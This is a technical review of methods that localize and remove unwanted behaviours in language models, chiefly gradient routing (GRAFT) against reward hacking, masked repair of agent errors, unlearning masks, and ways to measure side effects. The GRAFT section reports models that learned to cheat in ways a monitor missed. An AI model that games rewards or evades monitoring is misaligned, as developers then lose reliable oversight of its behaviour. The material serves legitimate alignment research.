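In reinforcement learning, a model can earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Developers can use a monitor to flag suspicious attempts, then give those attempts less reward. But this rewards the model for not being caught, so it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

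GRAFT, from Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, uses the monitor to choose which weights learn from an attempt, and leaves the reward alone. Earlier, Cloud and colleagues had applied gradient routing to reinforcement learning only with a tiny network that moved around a 5-by-5 grid. GRAFT works as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and add two small modules to every layer, one to keep and one to dispose of later. Their output is zero at first.
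2. Let the model attempt the task with both modules on, and score the attempts with the ordinary reward.
3. Update both modules on attempts that the monitor doesn't flag. On flagged attempts, update only the disposable module and double its gradient.
4. Alongside this, switch off the disposable module and train the kept module on a separate task that offers no way to cheat.
5. Remove the disposable module after training.

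Step 4 is called anchor training. Without it, the kept module would always train alongside the disposable one, even though users will get the kept module alone. In the main experiment, each round had 64 anchor attempts and 1,024 ordinary ones.

The modules add feed-forward units, and together they amount to about 0.7% of the weights of Qwen3-8B, the open model in the main experiment. Ward and colleagues also tried LoRAs, which separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRAs on the same matrix add together, so training on an unflagged attempt tends to change both in similar ways.

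Routing also requires a change to how the training algorithm scores attempts. It normally takes each attempt's reward and subtracts the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose a group has two flagged cheats with a reward of 1 each, an honest success with 1 and an honest failure with 0. The average is 0.75, so the success scores +0.25 and the failure −0.75. The kept module learns only from these two, so training would push it away from the failure more strongly than toward the success. GRAFT leaves the flagged attempts out of the average, which becomes 0.5, so the two scores become +0.5 and −0.5.

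### The change to Adam

Step 3 doubles the gradient to compensate for flagged attempts updating only one of the two modules. Without the doubling, the model would learn the flagged kind of cheating more slowly than the unflagged kinds, almost as if the monitor had lowered the reward.

The Adam optimiser would largely cancel this doubling, because it divides each step by its estimate of the gradient's size. Suppose every attempt is flagged and a weight's usual gradient is 0.01. Doubling makes the gradient 0.02, but the estimate also becomes 0.02, so their ratio stays at 1. In the kept module, Adam would similarly enlarge the steps to make up for the masked attempts.

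Ward and colleagues therefore estimate the size from the gradient as it would have been without routing:

size² ← β × size² + (1 − β) × (unrouted gradient)²

where β is a constant slightly below 1. In the example, the step is now 0.02 divided by 0.01, or twice the usual length. Momentum still uses the routed gradient.

### Reward hacking in Qwen3-8B

In the main experiment, the model solved arithmetic puzzles by filling in a short program, and it also had to return the code that checked the answer. This let it cheat in three ways, all by altering the puzzle or its check. The monitor could detect only one. Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data that included some cheating, so that it would reliably discover cheating during reinforcement learning. The resulting base model cheated in 4.7% of attempts.

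Penalising flagged attempts stopped the model from using the detectable method, but it still cheated in another way about 26% of the time. Its developer would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the cheating rate across all methods was 1.6% after ablation. The GRAFT model also did better than the base model on a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating. The paper's text reports a gain of about 16 percentage points, but a table in its appendix gives 79.2% for the GRAFT model and 60.2% for the base model, a gain of 19 points.

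The most informative comparison is a run with the same two modules and the same ablation but no routing. Much like a random-mask control, it shows what happens when the developer removes an equally large module that has no special contents. This model still cheated about 22% of the time and solved as many of the clean puzzles as the GRAFT model, so routing explains the drop in cheating but not the gain in skill. Anchor training doesn't seem to explain the drop. GRAFT without anchor training did about as well as the full method, and a model trained only on the anchor task did not learn to cheat but improved only slightly on the puzzles.

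Absorption probably contributed little to this success. Before ablation, the GRAFT model cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but used the detectable method and never adopted the others. It could already earn the reward that way, so it had little to gain by exploring. The kept module therefore had almost no undetected cheating to learn from. If the model had found an undetectable method first, the outcome might have been quite different.

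Six toy tasks provide a broader test, using a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M. In one, the reward function gave a bonus for certain filler words, and the monitor missed one of them. With penalties or filtering, the cheating that remained was again mostly undetected, while the model trained with GRAFT cheated least overall. In some of these tasks the model kept producing undetectable cheats throughout training, so a lack of exploration cannot explain the whole effect. GRAFT often helped even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cases it could recognise.

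The result depended on which cheats the monitor could see. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable kinds in an addition task, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. What the disposable module learned from one kind of cheat had apparently not carried over to the other.

### Supervised training on Qwen3-32B

Ward and colleagues also used GRAFT in supervised fine-tuning of a 32-billion-weight model on recorded attempts at multi-step coding tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and they flagged a random fifth of those, so about 44% of the unflagged data still involved cheating. For anchor training, they used a random 1% of the unflagged data without removing the cheating attempts.

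When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the model trained without routing cheated on about 80% of them. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30%. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on filtered data. These results come from one training run per method.

Without the prompt, the benefit was much less clear. Models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the model trained without routing solved more tasks without cheating than the one trained with GRAFT.

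Surprisingly, GRAFT cheated less than a model that had never seen any cheating. If routing had only prevented the kept module from learning to cheat, the rate should have been about 30%. Perhaps the kept module learned to counteract the disposable one. Suppose the probability of cheating is sigmoid(k + d), where k is the kept module's contribution and d is the disposable module's, and flagged examples have raised d to 3. Cheating occurs in 44% of the unflagged examples, and the model can match that rate only if k falls to about −3.2. Removing the disposable module then lowers the probability of cheating to 4%.

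Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the result is itself a side effect. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that won't cheat when told to isn't following its user's instructions, and that failing to do so is not always desirable.

### When routing is likely to fail

Some skills are too closely tied to the unwanted behaviour for routing to separate them. In a version of the toy sorting task, the model could earn reward by copying the list instead of sorting it. It learned to copy every time, so there were no correctly sorted lists to reinforce, and GRAFT could not teach it to sort. Penalties did slightly better because they gave sorting an advantage over copying. Useful and dangerous knowledge can also overlap. General biology includes much of what a person would need to know to make a biological weapon. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible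 with any method when the overlap is large.

Useful skills can also end up in the weights that the developer plans to remove. In GRAFT, unflagged attempts update both modules, so the disposable one learns part of the real task. Ward and colleagues tested the puzzle-trained model on other coding problems with five new prompt formats. In four of those formats, the disposable module had hardly increased cheating, yet removing it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

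Anchor training is sometimes necessary. Without it, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six toy tasks and below the untrained model's in another. A similar task that allows no cheating may be hard to obtain. Ward and colleagues got good results in the toy tasks by instead using the same task with a penalty for flagged attempts, but this brings back some of the pressure to evade the monitor.

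The experiments also used tasks and monitors for which penalties were known to fail, so they don't show how often developers would need GRAFT. The monitors followed simple rules, whereas a real one might be another language model with less predictable blind spots. When only half of the puzzle prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting, which changes only the training prompt, worked as well as GRAFT.

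Cloud co-wrote all four papers, so tests by other groups would be especially valuable. A separate method by Schoepf and colleagues (2025), which Shilov and colleagues cite, provides some related support. It moves unwanted knowledge into new units after training, and it still worked when only half of the bad examples had been identified.

For now, the case for routing is strongest when the monitor misses many bad examples but catches some that closely resemble them. Developers with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing, but they should keep at least one reliable check, such as careful human review, out of training. If Ward and colleagues had chosen among their comparison runs using only the reward and the monitor's flags, they would have picked a penalised model that cheated in 28% of its attempts.

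## Repairing a trained model with a masked objective

Developers have to set up gradient routing before the model learns the unwanted behaviour. But they often discover a fault only in a finished model, when it is too late to mask the loss on the examples that caused it. They then need corrective targets, as the two-weight model showed, though a mask can still limit what else the model learns from them.

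### The procedure

1. Reproduce the fault. Run the model many times on the prompts where it fails, and record how often it does.
2. Find where in the output the fault begins.
3. Write a corrected continuation from that point.
4. Put loss only on the correction. The prompt, the tool results and any faulty text stay in the context with a weight of 0.
5. Add a term that penalises change on other prompts.
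6. If necessary, restrict which weights can change.
7. Test the model on new versions of the failing prompts, on similar prompts where the old behaviour was right, and on unrelated tasks.

For step 2, the developer can cut the output at successive points and let the model continue several times from each. If eight of ten continuations succeed when they start just before the fourth step, but only one of ten succeeds when they start just after it, the fault is in the fourth step.

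Steps 4 and 5 give the objective

L(θ) = −( Σ wₜ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens) ) / N + λ × D_KL(θ, θ₀)

where wₜ is 1 for the tokens of the correction and 0 for all others, N is the number of correction tokens, and θ₀ is the faulty model before the repair. The KL term is an average over prompts that do not trigger the fault. Step 6 applies a parameter mask to the whole of each update, including momentum and weight decay.

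The parameter mask restricts every training step equally, while the KL term has no effect on the first. At the start θ equals θ₀, so the KL term and its gradient are both zero. If the first step has a side effect, the KL term can only pull the model back afterwards.

### One wrong step in an agent transcript

Suppose an agent has to find Alice's latest order. It correctly looks up her user number, 123, but then calls the tool `get_product` instead of `get_order`. (*Agentic-DPO*, a 2026 paper discussed below, uses a similar example.) The developer can build two training examples from this transcript.

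| Part of the transcript | Recovery example | Replacement example |
|---|---|---|
| Request for Alice's latest order | Context | Context |
| Call to `find_user` | Context | Context |
| Result giving user number 123 | Context | Context |
| Call to `get_product` | Context | Removed |
| Result of that call | Context | Removed |
| Remark that this was the wrong tool | Target | Removed |
| Call to `get_order` for user 123 | Target | Target |
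| End-of-turn marker | Target | Target |

The recovery example teaches the agent what to do after the mistake, and the replacement example teaches it to avoid the mistake. Suppose the agent makes the wrong call in 40% of runs and recovers in 20% of those, so it fails in 32% of runs. Raising the recovery rate to 90% cuts failures to 4%, but the agent still makes the wrong call in 40% of runs. Reducing wrong calls to 10% without improving recovery cuts failures to 8%. Doing both cuts them to 1%. Recovery training may be enough when a wrong call only wastes a query, but not when it deletes a file or sends an email.

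The mask on faulty text is needed only in the recovery example, where an unmasked loss would train the agent to call `get_product`. This would do more harm the less likely the agent already is to make the mistake, because unlikely targets have the largest gradients. An unmasked loss would change little if the agent already makes the wrong call almost every time, but it would teach the agent a new error if the developer has inserted a mistake that the agent would rarely make.

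Suppose the correction has three tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.90 and 0.90. Their average loss is 0.53. Suppose also that on an ordinary prompt the model has moved from an 80/20 split between two tokens to a 70/30 split. The KL divergence is 0.028, so with λ = 1 the correction accounts for most of the loss.

The prompts for the KL term matter as well as λ. They should include requests for which `get_product` is the right tool. Otherwise, the agent may learn to call `get_order` for everything.

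### Masking wrong steps in agent training

The simplest way to find wrong steps is to look for error messages. *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trains agents to fix software issues, uses pattern matching to find errors the terminal reports and masks the agent's response that led to each one. It doesn't mask responses whose errors occur while the agent is reproducing a bug or running tests, since those errors may be what the agent was looking for. The masking raised performance by more than two points. However, *SWE-Lego* used it in ordinary training on expert demonstrations, not to repair a finished model, and the gain was on the trained task, so the result is little evidence about side effects.

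A wrong step that runs normally, such as a call to `get_product` that returns a real product, produces no error message. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more thorough approach for an agent that operates graphical interfaces. A teacher scores each of the agent's actions and can take over after an error, and the record includes the error, why it was wrong and the recovery. The developers collect new attempts as the agent improves, so the data concentrates on the errors it still makes.

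A developer can also insert errors on purpose. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) puts a wrong tool call and its result before a randomly chosen expert step. The wrong call always uses a tool that the agent has, and the correct next action stays the same. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions about long videos by zooming in on segments. Some of the training transcripts include a deliberate move into the wrong segment. The loss covers the moves out of the wrong segment and on to the right one, but not the move into the wrong one. Inserted errors are easy to produce, but they may not resemble the ones the model makes by itself, so a repair should use the failures from step 1 where possible.

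The same mask can train a model to recover in the middle of an answer. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) keeps a problem and a faulty start to its solution as fixed context and puts loss only on a resampled continuation. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it if necessary. Training masks the first answer when it is wrong and keeps the loss on the critique and the revision. The training data also includes correct first answers, with an end marker after the critique so that the model learns to stop there. If every example contained an error, the model might learn to find fault with correct answers.

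*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) also masks wrong thoughts and actions. To limit forgetting, it retrains the base model on the original expert data and the corrected transcripts instead of continuing to train the existing agent. A developer who still has the original data should compare any repair with this kind of retraining.

Whichever method supplies the corrections, the developer should test the repaired agent by letting it run freely, rather than rely on the training loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models after pretraining, warns that the loss falls smoothly even when an agent is learning to invent its tool results because a mask is missing.

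No study has yet directly compared masked and unmasked repair. Such a study would start from one finished model with a known fault and train it on the same recovery examples, with the same N, once with loss on the faulty steps and once without. Another run would mask an equal number of randomly chosen steps. *SWE-Lego* comes closest, but its result is about how well an agent initially learns a task.

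### Token masks in unlearning

Unlearning is a form of repair that aims to remove something a model has learned, such as a person's private details. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the data whose content the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimising log p instead of −log p on the forget set.

Gradient ascent is hard to control because its gradient grows as the model forgets and its loss has no lower limit. It reverses the direction of the ordinary gradient but keeps its size, which increases as the target becomes less likely. With the unlikelihood loss used in SLUNG, the gradient on the target's logit is p, the probability the model gives the target, so it shrinks as the model forgets.

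A loss mask can restrict either method to the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge. TOFU, a common benchmark, contains questions and answers about invented authors. One question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer repeats the place and date before giving the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Gradient ascent on the whole answer would also make phrases like "the full name of the author" less likely, although many other answers use them. A selective mask would give the name a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. A developer could find such tokens automatically by comparing each token's probability under the model and under a copy trained without the forget set, much as TAME does for harmful advice.

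Even a perfect selection would not determine what the model writes in place of the name. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined a model that had never trained on the forget set. GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers about the missing authors to be hallucinations. Lowering the probability of the real name may therefore lead the model to write a false one.

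The same paper suggests that applying the loss to fewer tokens is not necessarily safer. Earlier unlearning methods usually masked the question and applied the loss only to the answer. Yuan and colleagues instead trained the model to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and applied this objective to both the question and the answer. When they masked the question, performance on the retain set became less stable. They show this for one method and only as curves, so the size of the effect is unclear.

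The loss's denominator may be part of the reason. If the loss is averaged over the answer alone, masking the question also gives each answer token more weight. However, directly varying the strength of the unlearning loss had little effect on performance on retained material, so the denominator probably does not explain everything.

### Holding similar answers in place

Yuan and colleagues also show why step 5 needs prompts close to the fault. They made Llama 3 8B Instruct unlearn what it knew about 20 real people. One method trained it to answer questions about them with a refusal such as "I don't know". The method also used an ordinary loss on questions about 20 other people, which was meant to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. They then tested the model on a third group of 20 people. Higher is better in every column of the table.

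| Method | Forgetting | Other people | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Refusal | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Refusal with answer preservation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The refusal spread to people the model was supposed to remember. The score for other people is a harmonic mean of several measures, so one measure near zero brings it close to zero. The average on general tasks fell much less, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have missed most of the damage.

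The ordinary loss failed because it raised the probability of the right answer without lowering that of the refusal. The answer-preservation loss compares the two directly:

L_AP = −(1/β) log sigmoid( β log( p(answer) / p(refusal) ) )

where β is a constant. Its gradient grows when the refusal gains on the answer. For the agent in the earlier example, the equivalent would be a loss that keeps `get_product` more likely than `get_order` on genuine product questions.

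### Weight masks in unlearning

Many unlearning methods also use a saliency mask, which allows changes only in the weights with large gradients on the forget set. Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, apply one to LoRA. An ordinary LoRA can alter every entry of a weight matrix, but theirs computes

output = W × input + ((BA) × M) × input

where the product of BA and M is element by element and M is 1 only for the salient weights. This gives the added matrices a definite location. SPARE edits an image generator, however, and its main benchmark run used no sparsity at all, so that result is not evidence that the mask helps.

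Developers often receive requests to remove data one after another, and a mask chosen once for a single repair may not suit the later ones. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, identify two reasons why repeated unlearning does increasing damage. Each round changes more weights, and it also partly erases data that later rounds are meant to remove, so a later round applied at full strength removes too much.

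Their method, ALKN, first fine-tunes a copy of the model to know the forget set better, then subtracts the change:

new weights = old weights − λ × (fine-tuned weights − old weights)

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and λ is 1, unlearning moves it to 0.46. ALKN controls the fine-tuning in three ways. It masks the gradients with a mask that changes during training, lowers the learning rate for weights that earlier rounds changed, and multiplies each token's loss by

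sigmoid( s × (p₀ − 1) )

where p₀ is the token's probability before the round and s is a constant. This is effectively a fractional loss mask. With s = 5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.38, while one that earlier rounds have reduced to 0.1 gets 0.01.

The gradient mask depends on a running score for each weight,

score ← score + λ × G_u × G_r − μ × M

where G_u is the gradient on the forget set, G_r is the gradient on the retain set, and M marks the weights that earlier rounds used. Only weights with scores above a threshold can change, and the threshold rises during training. Wuerkaixi and colleagues want to select weights that can serve both unlearning and retention, but the sign of the middle term is puzzling. If both gradients are positive, fine-tuning lowers the weight and the subtraction raises it, which increases the loss on the retain set. The sign may be a misprint,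 which their released code could settle.

ALKN was tested with Phi-1.5 on five successive groups of authors from the TOFU dataset. Overlap measures how closely the model's answers still match the text it should forget, and an overlap of about 0.35 counts as sufficient forgetting.

| Version | Overlap after round 1 | Utility after round 1 | Overlap after round 5 | Utility after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
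| Original model | 0.96 | 0.524 | 0.98 | 0.524 |
| ALKN | 0.37 | 0.513 | 0.33 | 0.453 |
| Without the gradient mask | 0.38 | 0.505 | 0.31 | 0.389 |
| Without the fractional loss weights | 0.36 | 0.502 | 0.23 | 0.335 |

In this direct comparison of masked and unmasked unlearning, the mask helped very little after one round but substantially after five. The version without the mask also forgot slightly more, which may account for some of its lost utility. The version without the fractional weights forgot far more than necessary, so its low utility is harder to interpret.

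The main results do not include a random mask. WAGLE, an earlier method that also selects weights, ended with a utility of 0.301, lower than ALKN without its gradient mask. But WAGLE uses a different unlearning objective, so the comparison does not show that its weight selection was worse than no selection.

ALKN retained 87% of the original utility on this test, although the paper's introduction claims more than 95%. The losses were larger when Llama 2 unlearned three Harry Potter books. Its score on the retain set fell from 0.69 to 0.46, and its score on a broad set of texts from 0.76 to 0.56.

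### FORGE: checking every edit

Two methods from October 2026 also locate a fault and limit the change, but they edit the weights directly instead of running a masked training loss. The first, FORGE, comes from Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, and corrects toxic text about demographic groups. It works on one prompt at a time:

1. Let the model write a continuation, always choosing the likeliest token, and score the toxicity of the text after each token.
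2. At the first point where the score exceeds a threshold, remove each of the last five tokens in turn. The one whose removal lowers the score most is the token to repair.
3. Try the model's 30 likeliest tokens at that position. Pick the likeliest safe one as the replacement, and mark the likeliest toxic ones for suppression.
4. Compute a small weight change that favours the replacement.
5. Generate the text again. Keep the edit if the toxicity score has risen by no more than 0.02, and otherwise undo it.

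FORGE can compute the change in two ways. The first edits the output layer, where a token's logit is a linear function of the weights. It finds the smallest change, within a restricted set of directions, that puts the safe token at least 0.1 logits ahead of the toxic ones. Other constraints preserve the most likely tokens on neutral prompts and at positions already repaired. The second edits middle and later layers and steers the change away from directions the model uses for neutral text.

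Hsu and colleagues used a few dozen prompts to repair five models of up to 3 billion weights, then tested the models on 1,886 other prompts. They defined bias as the total difference between each group's toxicity and the average over groups.

| Method | Reduction in bias (%) | Rise in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, output layer | 70.4 to 87.9 | 6.3 to 20.4 |
| FORGE, inner layers | 77.5 to 99.5 | 0.1 to 20.0 |
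| LoRA | −7.3 to 76.8 | 20.6 to 187.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.4 to 96.9 | 407 to 29,620 |

Full fine-tuning raised perplexity so much partly because training stopped too late. When Hsu and colleagues stopped GPT-2's training as soon as its perplexity exceeded 1.2 times the original, perplexity rose by 22.9% instead of 407%, and bias still fell by 82.6%. FORGE's inner-layer edit did better on both measures, raising perplexity by 3.1% and reducing bias by 94.1%. Hsu and colleagues did not repeat this check on the other four models.

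The fine-tuning baselines also penalised whole toxic continuations, not just the tokens responsible for the toxicity. FORGE had already located those tokens, so a loss mask that penalised only them would have been easy to add. Without a run using that mask, we can't tell whether fine-tuning did badly because it relies on gradients or because it penalised too much text.

FORGE's guarantees cover only the prompts it repairs. Its check requires only that an edit does not make the text noticeably worse, and on GPT-2 it rejected just one of 17 edits. The margin of 0.1 logits guarantees that the model outputs the safe token if it always chooses the most likely token, but if it samples, the safe token is only about 1.1 times as likely as the toxic one. Hsu and colleagues measured side effects by perplexity on Wikipedia text and did not test unrelated tasks.

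### ASTRA: computing a weight patch

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, repair coding models that use outdated software interfaces. For example, a model may still pass an argument that a library has removed. Their method, ASTRA, needs a description of the new interface and one correct solution. It words the prompt in four ways, feeds the model the correct solution after each, and finds every token that leads its strongest competitor by fewer than five logits. It tries to correct only these tokens, so the selection acts much like a loss mask.

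ASTRA then chooses a small set of units in the feed-forward layers and changes only what those units write into the model's internal representation. This part resembles a parameter mask. On average it changed between 0.22 and 0.95% of the units. To find the size of each correction, it solves a system of linear equations:

A × λ = γ

where γ lists how many logits each token still needs, λ lists the strengths of the corrections, and A records how each correction affects every token.

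Suppose two tokens each need a gain of 2 logits, and correcting either one by a given amount lowers the other by half that amount. Correcting the first token by 2 leaves the second needing 3, and correcting the second by 3 then lowers the first by 1.5. Solving for both together gives each a strength of 4 and a net gain of 2. The equations are only approximate in a real model, so ASTRA repeats the process for up to ten rounds. When Gu and colleagues corrected the tokens one after another instead, the share of tasks solved fell by 34.2 percentage points.

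Averaged over three models and two programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.1% to 66.7%, compared with 48.4% for STAR, the best competing method. The table compares ASTRA with ten training steps of an ordinary LoRA. The last two columns give the relative change in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference code, on programming problems that the repair did not involve.

| Model | Python, before / LoRA / ASTRA (%) | Rust, before / LoRA / ASTRA (%) | BLEU change, LoRA (%) | BLEU change, ASTRA (%) |
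|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 7.4 / 7.7 / 40.2 | 6.2 / 11.6 / 77.1 | −0.15 | −4.11 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.4 / 23.5 / 61.9 | 37.1 / 52.4 / 90.8 | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| OxCoder-9B | 20.3 / 45.2 / 47.3 | 32.5 / 74.3 / 82.8 | −2.37 | −2.03 |

ASTRA had the largest side effects on the smallest model. Its budget depends on the length of the answer, so the same repair changes a larger share of a small model's units. Gu and colleagues also chose the settings using the two larger models. LoRA did less damage to the small model but also repaired very little there. On OxCoder-9B, where LoRA worked well, the two methods had similar side effects.

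These side-effect figures come from repairing one Python problem at a time and testing the model on 32 other problems from the same benchmark. They do not cover abilities other than programming. Every repair started from the original weights, so the experiments do not show what happens when a developer applies many repairs to one model.

Some of ASTRA's findings may also apply to masked repair. Reducing the required lead from five logits to one lowered the score by 31.4 points, because a narrow lead on the repair prompt often disappeared when the prompt was reworded. Using one wording instead of four lowered it by 6.5 points. A developer writing corrections for a masked loss could vary the prompt's wording and continue training until the correction has a clear lead.

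Another problem with saliency masks is that the units that contribute most to a failure may not be the best ones to change to correct it. On average, the set of units that contributed most and the set that an unrestricted patch would change most shared at most a fifth of their combined members.

### Whether a repair lasts

A repair can pass every test and still leave the old behaviour intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied this with small models whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment, they took a model that could count how often one letter occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the training data, the second count was always a fixed amount above the first, so a model could keep its old counter and add a constant. If the difference is always 3, for example,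 it can count five of the first letter and correctly answer 8, but this method fails on strings where the difference is not 3.

Jain and colleagues call this kind of thin addition a wrapper. They found that removing a few weights or neurons could bring the old ability back, and that a few steps of further training on the original task also revived it. A simple linear classifier could still read the old answers from the model's internal representations. They found supporting results in a language model trained on short children's stories. The models were small and the tasks mostly artificial, so the study shows that repairs can fail this way but doesn't measure how often repairs of current models do.

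The refusal method in Yuan and colleagues' paper also seems to have hidden the model's knowledge without removing it. After the model had unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors with answer preservation, its replies about them had almost no overlap with the correct answers (0.03). Yet when the researchers supplied the text of those answers, the model still gave their tokens an average probability of 0.71. RMU quickly lost its effect under retraining, which suggests that it also left the knowledge in place.

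Masked repair could make wrappers more likely, because the KL term and the parameter mask both favour the smallest change that produces the correction, and that change may be a wrapper. A wrapper is acceptable for the agent that called the wrong tool, since the developer wants the agent to keep the ability to call `get_product`, but not when the aim is to remove private or dangerous knowledge.

FORGE's and ASTRA's published experiments don't train the repaired models further, so they don't show whether the repairs last. A useful test would take a masked and an unmasked repair that correct the fault equally often, then train both models further on ordinary data and on a few examples of the old fault. A third model that never had the fault, trained the same way, would show how quickly this training alone can produce it. If the fault appeared much faster in the model with the masked repair than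 in the other two, the mask would have reduced side effects but made the correction shallower.

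## Measuring side effects and comparing masks with other remedies

Most of the experiments described so far leave out at least one comparison that could have shown the mask to be useless. Running all the comparisons is practical with a small model. It takes four training runs per seed, all with the same starting weights and the same N, plus tests of the original model and of a saved checkpoint.

| Compare the masked model with | If the two behave alike |
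|---|---|
| The original model | The mask may have stopped the model from learning anything |
| Unmasked training | The mask had no effect |
| A random mask on the same number of tokens | Any mask of that size would do |
| A random mask that removes the same amount of loss | The choice of tokens mattered only because it removed more of the loss |
| Unmasked training stopped at the same target performance | The mask reduced side effects only because the model learned less |

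A selective mask often removes more loss than a random mask of the same size. Suppose a response has 40 hard tokens with a loss of 2.5 each and 60 easy ones with a loss of 0.2 each, for a total of 112. Masking the hard tokens removes 100, or 89% of the loss, while masking a random 40 tokens removes about 45. A random mask would have to cover about 89 tokens to remove as much, leaving only 11 to train on. The fairer control suggested for TAME masks tokens that are equally unlikely but have low scores, so it matches both the count and the loss. This control needs enough hard tokens outside the selective mask. Here there are none, so the developer would have to test a smaller mask. For a parameter mask, the control should match the total change in the weights.

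Hardly any of the studies make the last comparison, although it tests the most obvious alternative explanation. Suppose unmasked training raises the target score from 50 to 70 and lowers the score on other tasks from 80 to 70, while the masked model ends at 62 and 77. The mask seems to have prevented 70% of the forgetting, but it helped only if the unmasked model scored clearly below 77 on other tasks when it reached 62 on the target. Otherwise, stopping unmasked training at that point would have worked just as well. The target score also has to measure the wanted skill alone, because a test that rewards the unwanted behaviour too would make a successful mask look like a failure to learn.

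In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this kind of control in several experiments, training every model to the same loss on the new data before measuring forgetting. They also show that LoRA doesn't always forget less than full fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model of 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more.

If the mask depends on a score, it is worth adding a run that masks the lowest-scoring tokens instead. Paulo and colleagues tested their attribution scores in both directions, and by filtering whole examples they could either strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. If a score works in only one direction, something other than the score may explain the result.

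### Counting losses question by question

Average accuracy can hide large losses, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another has the same average. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compare the answers to each question before and after training. They define forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and count those that go from wrong to right separately.

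Some of these changes are luck, since a model can guess correctly once and incorrectly the next time. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues subtract

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a is the accuracy. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right both before and after training, but loses 120 and gains 120. The average shows no change at all. The raw forgetting is 12%, the correction is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, and so the corrected forgetting is 9%.

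The correction is probably too small. If the model knows the same 60% of the answers throughout and guesses at the other 40%, it also scores 70% both times, but luck alone turns 0.4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5% of the questions from right to wrong. The formula gives 3% because it applies the average error rate to the lucky guesses, which fall on questions the model doesn't know and gets wrong 3/4 of the time. A simple check is to test the original model twice with different random samples and count how many answers change.

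Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning, for example, produced substantial gains in mathematics but losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. They caution that when a model starts to be marked wrong on a question, it has not always lost the knowledge. A model specialised in coding might answer a question about US presidents and then continue with code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

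Average perplexity has the same weakness. If perplexity rises tenfold on one token in ten and stays the same on the rest, the overall figure rises by only 26%. A breakdown by type of token, like the one Masud and Parvez made, avoids this, but it should include figures for the original model.

### Testing close to the training data

A loss can also barely show on general benchmarks. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish and English sentence pairs. They tested whether it could still follow instructions about a translation, such as to use formal language, change the grammatical gender or make the text shorter. With one remedy, the average on these instructions fell from 71.1 to 35.3, while the average on general tasks fell by only 1.7 points. When asked for a formal translation, the model used the informal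 Spanish word for "with you".

Tests for unwanted behaviour need to resemble the training data too. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat examples. On the standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Diluting the insecure code had largely made emergent misalignment depend on a cue, though it seemed to prevent it on the standard questions.

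The same paper revises the result on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed no clear effect.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test a mask, but a masked model could have the same problem because any harmful tokens the mask misses still train the model in that context. Putting TAME's test questions in a medical setting would be an easy way to look for hidden misalignment.

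### Looking for changes nobody predicted

All of these tests require someone to guess what might have changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate the guessing:

1. Group a large set of prompts by topic, and have the original and the changed model answer each one.
2. For each topic, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
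3. Give that description to a second language model, along with new answers whose source is hidden, and have it score how well each one fits either model.
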